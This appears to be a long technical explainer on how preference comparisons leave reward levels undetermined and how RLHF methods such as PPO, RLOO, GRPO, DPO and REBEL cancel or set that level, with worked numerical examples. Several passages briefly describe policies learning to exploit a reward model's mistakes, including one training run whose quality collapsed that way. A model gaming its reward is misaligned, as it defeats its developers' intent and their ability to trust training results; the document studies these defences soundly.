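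Second, the learner multiplies the probability of each action by exp(f(s, a)/η) and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. A larger η makes the policy change less. After K rounds, the learner picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for a whole episode.

The estimated improvement compares the policy π with a reference, the behaviour policy μ. If the critic is correct, the estimate equals J(π) − J(μ), the expected return of π minus that of μ. Adding a constant to every rating at a given step changes f(sₕ, π) and f(sₕ, aₕ) equally, so the constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

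The proof also needs a reference. Let g(τ) be the error in a candidate's return for trajectory τ. Comparisons can't reveal its average, so Ren and Xie subtract the average under the behaviour policy, taking an equal share from each of the H steps, and show that

(E_π[g] − E_μ[g])² ≤ H C_sa Var_μ(g).

The mean squared error in return differences is twice the variance on the right-hand side, so comparisons control that variance. A policy's estimated expected return relative to μ is therefore accurate if the estimated return differences are accurate on the data and the data cover the policy's individual steps.

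The underlying idea comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), which studies learning from one score per trajectory. It proves that a small error in total reward on the data implies a small error for another policy, up to a factor of about H³C_sa. To see why coverage of single steps can be enough, suppose the behaviour policy is Markov, so it chooses actions using only the current state. Given the state at some step, what happened before is independent of what happens after, so the variance of the total error is the variance of the error before that state plus the variance of the error after it. If the total error hardly varies, neither part can vary much, so the error accumulated on the way to a state must depend almost entirely on the state. The step errors are therefore nearly a form of potential shaping, which shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount when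 all episodes start in the same state.

If the critic and reward classes are rich enough and the learner runs at least as many rounds as it has pairs, the number of pairs needed for a shortfall of ε grows as H⁴C_sa/ε², ignoring logarithms and constants of the preference model. Those constants can grow exponentially with H. Ren and Xie prove that with one noisy numerical score per trajectory, H⁴/ε² is the best possible dependence on H and ε, even when coverage is good. If the learner saw a reward after every step, the known lower bound would be H³/ε².

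### Why the two results are compatible

In the example with actions a and b, the last action always differs from the one before. A Markov policy can't produce such data when there is only one state, because its choice of action can't depend on the previous action. Ren and Xie assume a Markov behaviour policy, so their theorem doesn't apply to this dataset.

A Markov policy that chose each action half the time would produce all four endings equally often. One pair in eight would compare two a's with two b's, and people would prefer the two a's with probability 0.881 under one reward function and 0.119 under the other. A few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to identify the correct reward function. C_sa is 2 for both datasets, but only the random policy's dataset contains the combinations that distinguish the reward functions.

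Including the previous action in the state would make the recorded behaviour Markov, but the state "the previous action was a" would then never appear together with action a. C_sa would therefore be infinite for the policy that plays a twice, so one of the theorem's conditions would still fail.

OPAC's better coverage comes from assumptions about the data and the rewards that FREEHAND can use as well. If μ supplies both trajectories in each pair and also serves as FREEHAND's reference, and all candidates are sums of step rewards, then inserting the inequality for g into the definition of FREEHAND's coefficient gives C ≤ √(H C_sa / 2). For example, suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the target follows one particular sequence. That sequence makes up about one in a million recorded trajectories, so √C_tr is 1,024, while the new bound on C is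 about 4.5.

Those assumptions exclude some tasks that FREEHAND can handle, such as the one that rewards a robot only if it inspects both rooms. OPAC's critic class must also be able to represent the result of a one-step update for every candidate reward function and policy. FREEHAND has no critic, but it needs either the true dynamics or a fitted model of them.

### Comparing actions in the same state

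In another version of FREEHAND, raters compare two actions in the same state. The method assumes that they judge each action by the expected return from taking it and then acting optimally. The learner fits a function to these choices and takes the highest-scoring action in each state. The missing constant may differ from state to state, but the learner only compares actions within a state, so it doesn't need to subtract a reference.

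The data must cover the states that an optimal policy visits, including both its actions there and the alternatives. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee also requires that near-ties between the best action and the others be rare. If the best action is always better by at least a fixed amount, the number of answers needed grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The link constant depends on the largest difference in value between actions, which is often much smaller than the largest difference in return. As with the regret model, the difficulty is that raters must recognise optimal decisions.

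### Turning comparisons into ordinary rewards

When the learner can run new trajectories and ask about them, it can use a single trajectory as the reference for everything. Wang and colleagues put an interface called P2R between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It runs a random policy once and saves the resulting trajectory, τ₀. Whenever the algorithm needs a return for a trajectory τ, the interface does one of the following:

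- If it has already labelled τ, it gives the same label again.
- If all the remaining candidate return functions nearly agree on R(τ) − R(τ₀), it returns one of their values without asking anyone.
- Otherwise, it has people compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the observed frequency into a return difference by inverting the link, and discards the candidates that fit the labels collected so far too poorly.

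For example, let τ₀ be the corridor walk with one wait, which has a return of 1. If people choose the direct walk over τ₀ 73 times out of 100, the direct walk's label is log(73/27) = 0.99. Its true return is 2, so the label is about 1 too low. All other labels are also too low by about 1, the return of τ₀, so the best policy stays the same.

Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more runs of the environment than it would with observed rewards, if it tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of questions for raters depends on how hard the return function is to learn and how much accuracy the algorithm needs, but not directly on how many runs it makes. Asking raters about every new trajectory would add to their work with each run and force training to pause for their answers. Learning the full reward function beforehand would avoid the pauses, but finding the right trajectories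 to ask about could be as hard as the original task.

A random policy is likely to produce a poor τ₀, and the learner could then need many more answers. Suppose the learner wants to measure the direct walk and the walk with one wait, each with a standard error of 0.1. If τ₀ has two waits, the return differences are 2 and 1, and about 1,500 answers in total are enough. If τ₀ has six waits, the differences are 6 and 5, where the logistic curve is much flatter, and the learner needs about 56,000. The theorem's bound accounts for this through the smallest slope of the link, but a designer could greatly reduce the number of answers needed by replacing τ₀ once the robot has found a better trajectory.

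The interface can also compare single steps with a fixed step, which suits algorithms that expect a reward after each action. The labels then differ from the true rewards by the same amount at every step. This is harmless for Wang and colleagues, whose episodes all have the same length, but it would cause a problem in the corridor. If the fixed step is a wait, every ordinary step gets a label of 0 and the step to the door gets 5. Every complete walk then has a return of 5, so the robot has no reason to hurry.

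### Optimism about a difference

P2R treats the reinforcement learning algorithm as a closed box. For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues save questions by changing the algorithm itself. Their method, P-OMLE, keeps all the return functions and models of the dynamics that fit the data well. In each round it searches for the policy, return function and model that together give the largest value of

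expected return of π − R(τ₀).

The learner runs that policy, asks a person to compare the result with τ₀, collects more data about the dynamics and updates both sets. If the policy does as well as expected, the learner has found a good policy. If it doesn't, either the answers are evidence against the return function that made it look good, or the new data are evidence against the model. The bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to the complexity measure for the return class, while the bound for P2R with the same base algorithm grows with the cube of that measure. But unlike P2R's, this bound also depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn.

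Rankings could reduce the number of questions further. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, a ranking of five copies of τ and five copies of τ₀ counts as five independent comparisons. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank identical copies independently, so this saving may exist only in the model.

*Outcome-based online reinforcement learning* (Fan Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also applies optimism to a policy's value minus a reference value, and covers both numerical outcomes and preferences. According to Ren and Xie, the number of episodes its algorithm for numerical outcomes needs grows with C_cov H³/ε², where C_cov is the coverage that the best single dataset could provide for all policies at once. The paper also proves that in some tasks, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from step rewards.

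A learner doesn't need a fixed reference if it works with pairs of policies from the start. PbOP, the algorithm of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, uses choice probabilities instead of returns. It keeps every policy that could still be unbeaten and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain, so each serves as the reference for the other.

Some learners can choose which trajectories to ask raters about but can't collect new ones. Yang and colleagues study this case with OPRIDE, which searches a recorded dataset for informative pairs to show to raters. New questions can reduce uncertainty about the pairs in the dataset, but they can't supply missing trajectories. In the example with actions a and b, raters are equally likely to prefer either trajectory in any pair from the recorded data.

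### Which of these algorithms can run

The guarantees above limit how much data a learner needs, but some of the algorithms require a search that no known method can do quickly. FREEHAND's planning step looks for the best policy against the worst return function in a complicated set, which is hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty:

max over π, min over R of J_R(π) − E_ref[R] − λ log-likelihood(R),

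where λ sets the price of fitting the answers badly. With neural networks for π and R, the learner can improve both by small gradient steps. Each step for R lowers the return of a trajectory from the current policy, raises the return of one from the reference and improves the fit to a recorded answer. Without the reference term the problem would have no solution, because R could reduce the objective forever by lowering all returns together, with no loss of fit. The theorem covers exact planning, not this approximation.

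OPAC's policy update is a simple formula, but its joint search for a critic and a reward function may be hard when the function class is rich. The version of FREEHAND for comparing actions is easier to run because it only fits a function and picks the highest-scoring action.

Among the methods that choose their own comparisons, P2R is computationally efficient in tasks with small, finite sets of states and actions when people compare single steps. For comparisons of whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with an algorithm that searches jointly over policies and models of the dynamics, and they do not claim that this version is efficient. P-OMLE requires the same kind of search. Wang and colleagues describe PbOP as computationally inefficient in general, even with few states and actions.

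They also give an efficient way to find an unbeaten policy when people's preferences depend only on where two trajectories end. Two copies of a learning algorithm each act in their own copy of the environment. After every episode, a person compares the two final states, and the learner that reached the preferred one receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. Each learner's rewards keep changing as its opponent changes, so the algorithm must perform well even when an adversary chooses the rewards. Such algorithms exist for small finite tasks and some larger ones with linear structure. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with equal strength, each learner's policies, averaged over many episodes, approach an equal mixture of the three. Because each learner is compared with an opponent that is also improving, the method needs neither a return function nor a fixed reference.

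## How reward models and policies are trained when the level is arbitrary

Working systems mostly use simpler algorithms than FREEHAND or P-OMLE. Developers often shift a reward model's scores to a convenient level before training a policy on them. With the usual policy-learning algorithms, the level doesn't affect the average policy update, but the shift still helps because a badly placed level adds noise to training.

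### Centring the scores

Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward model's output to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine its level. The standard deviation was 1 for the simulated robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. The smaller value let them keep the training settings that suited the games' real rewards, though changing those settings would have worked equally well.

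Subtracting the mean shifts the reward at every step by the same amount. This was harmless in these experiments because the researchers had removed early endings. For example, when a simulated robot fell over, it received a penalty and the episode continued. In the corridor, if the robot hardly ever reached the door, subtracting the mean would raise the reward for an ordinary step from −1 to about 0 and remove the incentive to hurry.

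A language model usually receives one reward for a whole response, so centring its rewards shifts every return by the same constant. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but only eight independent return differences. Before training the policy, the researchers added a constant to all the reward model's scores so that responses written by people scored 0 on average.

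Subtracting a single number from every reward can't remove a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. If the human-written responses score 3 for a recipe request and 13 for a medical question, subtracting the average of 8 changes these scores to −5 and 5, and the arbitrary gap of 10 remains.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set a level for each prompt by adding a penalty to the reward model's loss. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the penalty is

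η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where η is a small positive number. Their purpose was to combine the scores of several reward models, which might otherwise have had different levels.

If each response appears in only one pair, the penalty can set the level without affecting the difference, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the difference between the two scores and the penalty only on their sum. Two responses whose scores differ by 1 therefore score 0.5 and −0.5. When a response appears in several pairs, the penalty also shrinks the differences. If people compare the three walks to the door equally often, η = 0.01 reduces the estimated gap between neighbouring walks from 1 to about 0.95, and η = 0.1 reduces it to about 0.70.

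Training libraries differ in whether they apply such a penalty by default. Hugging Face's TRL library leaves it off unless the user asks for it, though the library's guide, *Reward Modeling*, recommends η = 0.01 and notes that developers often subtract the average score after training instead. EasyDeL uses a default coefficient of 0.1, and its *Reward Model Training* explains that centring helps to prevent very high or very low scores for all inputs. The developers of ChatGLM, a Chinese language model, added a term that pulls scores towards zero because the distribution of scores fluctuated a great deal during training (*ChatGLM-RLHF*, 2024).

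Very large scores can also cause rounding errors. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the representable numbers just above 1,000 are 4 apart. Scores of 1,002 and 1,001 both round to 1,000, which erases the difference inferred from people's answers.

### Why a constant cancels from the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the current policy and make the good ones more likely. For a response y to a prompt x, the simplest method, called REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

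r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x),

where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. On average, this increases the expected reward. Adding a constant c to the reward adds c ∇log π(y | x) to the update, and the average of this extra term is

c Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = c Σ ∇π(y | x) = c ∇ Σ π(y | x) = c ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others. Adding the same constant to every response's reward therefore does not change the average update. The constant may depend on the prompt, but not on the response. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) credits Williams (1992) with the general rule that a learner can subtract from the reward any number that is independent of the sampled response, called a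 baseline, without changing the average update.

Individual updates can still change a lot. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with probabilities σ(θ) and 1 − σ(θ), and θ starts at 0, so each has probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. The table shows the update after one sample, before multiplying by the learning rate.

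| Rewards | Update if the learner samples the first | Update if it samples the second | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 102 and 101 | 51 | −50.5 | 0.25 | 50.75 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

To estimate the average update with a standard error of 0.05, the learner needs 225 samples with the first pair of rewards and about a million with the second. With the third pair, a single sample gives the average exactly.

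A large constant added to the rewards can also push training far in the wrong direction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and rewards of 102 and 101, sampling the worse response once moves θ to −5.05. The probability of the better response falls from 0.5 to 0.006, so the learner will rarely sample it again and may take a long time to recover. With rewards of 2 and 1, the same sample lowers that probability only to 0.49.

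Many systems, including InstructGPT, reduce this noise with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). As Liu and colleagues explain, PPO limits the size of each change to the policy and uses a value function to reduce the variance of its updates. The value function is usually a neural network that predicts the expected reward. The learner uses the actual reward minus this prediction, so if the prediction is 101.5, rewards of 102 and 101 become 0.5 and −0.5.

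But the value network has to learn the arbitrary level first. If it starts by predicting 0 when rewards are around 101.5, early policy updates are as noisy as they would be without a baseline. If each training step closes 1% of the remaining gap, the prediction takes about 460 steps to come within 1 of the average reward. Centring the rewards beforehand avoids most of this delay. Ouyang and colleagues also started their value network from a copy of the reward model, which should help if the copy includes the same constant.

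### Averages over several responses

A learner can also measure a prompt's level directly by sampling several responses to it. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, samples k responses and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each one:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1).

Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The baseline for the first is the mean of the other three, (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33, so its adjusted reward is 2.67. The adjusted rewards for the others are 0, −1.33 and −1.33. If the reward model adds 100 to every response's reward, each baseline also rises by 100 and the adjusted rewards stay the same. Baselines are computed separately for each prompt, so this holds even if the constant differs between prompts.

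*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains why RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of its baseline. This keeps the baseline independent of the response being evaluated, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Including the response's own reward would multiply the average update by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of responses sampled for the prompt. With four responses, the average update would be 25% smaller but have the same direction.

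Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the RLOO baseline as similar to a parameter-free value function. It requires more sampling but saves the memory a value network would use. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, lists the same advantage over PPO. The saving is large because the value network can have billions of parameters.

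Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in its standard form, also subtracts the average reward for the prompt's group of responses, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With two responses, rewards of 2 and 1 become 1 and −1, as do rewards of 102 and 101. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of training recipes for TRL, GRPO comes from the paper *DeepSeekMath*, which used it to improve mathematical reasoning.

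Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit as well as the level, so rewards of 2 and 1.99 also become 1 and −1. A near-tie on one prompt then influences the policy as much as a clear difference on another. This matters when improving the responses to one prompt worsens the responses to another, because the best compromise depends on the sizes of the differences. A variant called Lite PPO divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which keeps differences on separate prompts in proportion.

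Subtracting the group average removes the level of the rewards even when that level is meaningful. In training on math problems, a program can often check the answers and give 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. If all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every adjusted reward is 0. Neither group changes the policy, although the original rewards show that the model can solve one problem and not the other.

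### The best policy under a KL penalty

A policy that only pursues a high score can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers often discourage this by charging the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The charge is a multiple α of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. (Papers usually call the multiple β, a letter that stands for a rater's noise parameter above.) For each prompt, the learner maximises

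Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − α Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = α log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x).

Putting this expression for the reward into the learner's objective turns it into

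α log Z(x) − α Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π\*(y | x)].

The first term doesn't depend on the learner's policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*.

Adding c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies each exponential by exp(c(x)/α). Z(x) increases by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. For example, let the reference policy give two responses a probability of 0.5 each, let α = 1, and let the rewards be 2 and 1. The first response then has probability

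0.5 × 7.39 / (0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 × 2.72) = 0.731.

Raising the rewards to 102 and 101 multiplies both exponentials by e¹⁰⁰ and again gives 0.731. Only the highest achievable value of the objective, α log Z(x), changes, from 1.62 to 101.62. A developer who watches this number during training can't tell from its level whether the responses are good.

When two responses have equal starting probabilities, the best policy chooses between them as a Bradley–Terry rater with noise parameter 1/α would. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving α, so the unit of the rewards matters here even though their level does not.

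The KL penalty can be applied to the reward or to the loss. *Aligning to What?* (2025) uses a version of RLOO that subtracts α log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] from each response's reward. According to Lambert, GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss instead. Lambert also reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved towards training for reasoning, and that many implementations turn them off.

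If α = 0, the best policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse, because the policy ignores minority preferences. Adding a constant still has no effect, since it doesn't change which reward is highest.

### Direct preference optimisation

If the level of the reward doesn't affect the best policy, a learner may not need a separate reward model at all. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 how to train a policy directly on comparisons, with a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It starts from the formula that expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

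r(x, y) = α log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x).

The learner can compute the first term for any candidate policy, because a language model assigns a probability to every response. Computing the second term is infeasible, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000.

But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it has the same value for both responses in a comparison. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, and subtracting one reward from the other, gives

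r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = α log[π\*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − α log[π\*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)].

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Replacing π\* with the policy π that the learner is training gives a predicted probability for the person's choice:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ(α log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − α log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

The learner adjusts π to lower the cross-entropy loss on people's answers. Liu and colleagues describe this as maximum-likelihood estimation in which the policy's own log-probabilities supply the return differences.

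In the example with two responses, training starts with π = π_ref, so the predicted probability is 0.5. If raters choose the first response 73.1% of the time and α = 1, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two logarithms is 1. The policy then gives the responses probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. If both stages worked perfectly, training a reward model and then maximising its score under the KL penalty would produce the same policy.

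DPO also produces a score for each response, α log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. In the example, the scores are log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.62. They differ by 1, as the true rewards do, but the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 sets their level. DPO therefore gives the same scores whether the true rewards are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Contrastive preference learning sets the level of its scores the same way.

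This requirement applies to all possible responses together, but people compare only a few of them. Suppose nobody has compared a third response with the first two, and the reference policy gives each of the three a probability of one third. A policy with probabilities of 0.0731, 0.0269 and 0.90 fits the comparisons between the first two responses as well as one with 0.487, 0.179 and 0.333, because the ratio between the first two probabilities is the same. DPO could therefore give 90% of the probability to a response that raters might consider terrible.

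No comparison connects the third response to the others, so its reward has its own undetermined constant. A reward model has the same gap in its training data, but an algorithm that samples new responses will soon sample the third one, and the reward model will score it. The score is useful only if the reward model generalises well to responses of that kind.

Raheja and Pochhi attribute likelihood displacement, a known failure of DPO, to the limitations of fixed datasets. They also report a theorem that methods like DPO need data covering the responses of every policy, whereas methods that generate new responses need to cover only those of the best policy. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy network can represent people's preferences well, and that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or the preference model may be wrong.

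### Fitting reward differences with REBEL

REBEL combines DPO's cancellation with a reward model and fresh responses. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start with a policy π_t and sample a pair of responses to each prompt. One response, y, comes from the current policy. The other, y′, comes from either the current policy or a fixed dataset. The reward model scores both, and the learner looks for a new policy π that makes

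(1/η) (log[π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] − log[π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x)])

as close as possible to r(x, y) − r(x, y′), using a squared-error loss. Here η is a learning rate that plays the part of 1/α. Trying to predict a single reward in this way would require Z(x), but the difference does not.

If the new policy fits every difference exactly, some function c(x) satisfies

(1/η) log[π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] = r(x, y) + c(x)

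for all responses. The probabilities must add up to 1, so c(x) can take only one value for each prompt, and the new policy is proportional to π_t(y | x) exp(η r(x, y)). This has the same form as OPAC's policy update, with the reward in place of the critic's rating.

The next round starts from the new policy, so the changes accumulate. With η = 1 and two initially equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1, the better response has probability 0.731 after one round, 0.881 after two and 0.953 after three. Its probability approaches 1 unless the rewards also include a penalty for departing from the original model.

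DPO learns from a person's choice between two responses, which shows only which one they preferred. REBEL's training signal also includes how much higher the reward model scores one response than the other. This gives REBEL more information per pair, but any error in the size of the score difference passes into the policy.

PPO usually keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the value network and the reward model. REBEL needs no value network and drops PPO's limits on individual updates. When Gao and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts, REBEL outperformed PPO, DPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. On image generation, it learned faster than PPO at first and eventually reached similar performance. These results show that a learner can do well with reward differences alone, but they don't isolate the benefit of cancelling the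 constant, because RLOO cancels it too.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often use several of these methods in sequence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models on example answers, then with DPO, then with GRPO, and also tests DPO and GRPO in the opposite order. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) still uses RLOO to train models that reason before they answer. Liu and colleagues describe PPO as the dominant method in early large systems and still an important baseline.

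KL penalties have declined sharply across the recipes in Hugging Face's list. The RLOO recipe gives the penalty a weight of 0.03, and the recipe based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 uses 0.001. Several newer variants of GRPO, including DAPO and GSPO, use 0. In those variants, subtracting the group average removes each prompt's constant without using Z(x).

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training the Beam language model with GRPO, using another language model to compare each new response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt. Models that judge pairs can favour whichever response they read first, so Beam's developers kept the order the same for all responses to a prompt. They did this so that the bias would cancel when GRPO subtracted the group average.

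The cancellation is exact only if the bias adds the same amount to every response's reward. Suppose two responses would beat the reference with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.881, and the bias adds 1 to the log-odds of both. The probabilities become 0.731 and 0.953, so the order stays the same but the gap shrinks from 0.381 to 0.222.

Beam's developers also tried asking the judge to score each response separately. The scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range, and training on comparisons worked better. Another version used the judge's numerical strength of preference, but this often gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny differences in quality. So the way a system turns judgments into rewards can matter a good deal even when the level cancels. In the first attempt at this stage of training, Beam's quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to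 exploit the reward model. The final version improved throughout training, and its predicted win rate against another model, GLM 5.2, was 56.5%, close to the 56.3% measured with human raters.

### Rewards per response and rewards per token

These cancellations require the added constant to be the same for every response to a prompt. Models like InstructGPT meet this condition because they receive the reward model's score once, at the end of the response. If a developer instead added a constant to the reward for every token, it would change the total reward more for long responses than for short ones.

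Suppose a 100-token response has a reward of 2 and a 200-token response has a reward of 1. The reference policy gives them equal probability, and α = 1.

| Change to the rewards | Reward of the short response | Reward of the long response | Probability of the short response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 added per response | 4 | 3 | 0.731 |
| 0.02 added per token | 4 | 5 | 0.269 |

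The token bonus is a per-step shift, like the one that made the robot prefer the longer route to its goal. Subtracting a group average doesn't remove it, because the total bonus differs between responses of different lengths.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty at every token, but the total penalty doesn't grow by a fixed amount with each token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token penalties add up to α log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], which is the penalty for the whole response. The total penalty is zero even for a long response if the policy and the reference policy assign it the same probability.

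Language models can still learn to write too much if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Centring can't remove this bias because it is part of the return difference. *ChatGLM-RLHF* reports that raters tend to prefer longer answers. To keep the reward model from relying on length, ChatGLM's developers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data. Beam's developers instead subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the length of the final answer.

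## Uses of a learned reward that need an absolute level

The simplest use of a reward model besides training a policy is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This doesn't need an absolute level, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer scores highest. Other uses do need one, because the constant doesn't cancel when a score is compared with a number that doesn't contain it, such as another model's score, a fixed threshold or the score of an answer to a different prompt.

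### Taking the lowest of several scores

Developers can combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, to defend against policies that exploit a reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks.

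A cautious way to combine the scores is to take the lowest. Suppose two reward models score two answers to the same prompt.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 1 |
| Second model | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest score if the second model's scores are 10 higher | 3 | 1 |
| Average score | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average score if the second model's scores are 10 higher | 6.5 | 6 |

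Adding 10 to the second model's scores doesn't change its predictions of people's choices, but it changes the winner by minimum score from B to A. When the levels are far apart, the minimum always comes from the model with the lower level. The average doesn't have this problem, since A leads by 0.5 with or without the added 10. The median of three or more models has the same problem as the minimum, and so does the average minus the standard deviation, which for two models equals the minimum.

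Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used their penalty on the sum of each pair's scores to bring the models to similar levels. Even then, the minimum did worse than the other rules. No rule can correct a mistake that all the models share. For example, assistants trained on the ensembles still overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more models removes their independent errors but not any bias they share.

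### Combining different goals

Developers who want answers that are both helpful and harmless may train a reward model for each goal. If they add the two scores, the unknown constant in each score doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt rank, because it changes every answer's total by the same amount. But a sum lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on the other.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example. One answer beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on each goal. Another beats it with probability 0.45 on the first goal and 0.99 on the second. The scores relative to the reference are 2.20 and 2.20 for the first answer and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second, so both totals are 4.39. They propose replacing each score r with

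log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference answer's score, and then adding the results. If judgments on the two goals are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats the reference on both. That probability is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so the first answer now wins.

This works only if the developer subtracts the reference score. Suppose the first goal's reward model gives every answer to this prompt a raw score 5 higher than its score relative to the reference. If the developer skips the subtraction, the two probabilities become 0.90 and 0.98, and the second answer wins. Wang and colleagues note that any nonlinear transformation of the reward is sensitive to the prompt's constant.

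The reference also determines how good an answer must be before further improvement adds little to the transformed reward. With a KL weight of 1, raising an answer's probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the best policy about 10 times as likely to produce it under the original reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. In experiments with dialogue data, the transformed rewards produced better policies than the plain sum of the original rewards at every strength of KL penalty.

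For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal is harmless whatever the prompt, so its score is a sensible zero point for every prompt. For helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used the 85th percentile of their scores. This is a weaker reference because if all 64 answers to a hard question are bad, the 85th percentile is the score of a bad answer.

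### Thresholds and different prompts

Suppose a medical chatbot sends an answer only if it scores above 0, and otherwise refers the user to a doctor. Two answers to a question score 1 and −1, so the chatbot can send only the first. If the reward model's scores for this question were all 10 higher, the chatbot could send either answer, and if they were all 10 lower, it could send neither. The comparisons used to train the reward model fit all three sets of scores equally well.

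A developer can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on a difference between scores. Raters compare the chatbot's answers with the message "please see a doctor", and the chatbot sends an answer only if raters would prefer it to that message with probability at least 0.8, which means the answer's score must be at least 1.39 higher than the message's.

Comparing scores across prompts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring half of a set of answers for further training. Two answers to a recipe prompt score 2 and 0, and two answers to a medical prompt score 11 and 9, so the developer keeps both medical answers and discards both recipes. If the medical scores were 10 lower, the same rule would keep the better answer to each prompt. As with a policy and its reference, comparing two language models by their average scores is safe if both answer the same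 prompts.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Arbitrary levels also make it hard to tell whether two reward functions agree. Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a recipe request 1 and −1, and two answers to a medical question 11 and 9. Another model scores the same four answers −1, 1, 9 and 11. The models disagree about which answer is better on both prompts, but their scores have a correlation of 0.92 because both put the medical answers at a higher level. Subtracting each model's average score for each prompt gives the correct correlation of −1.

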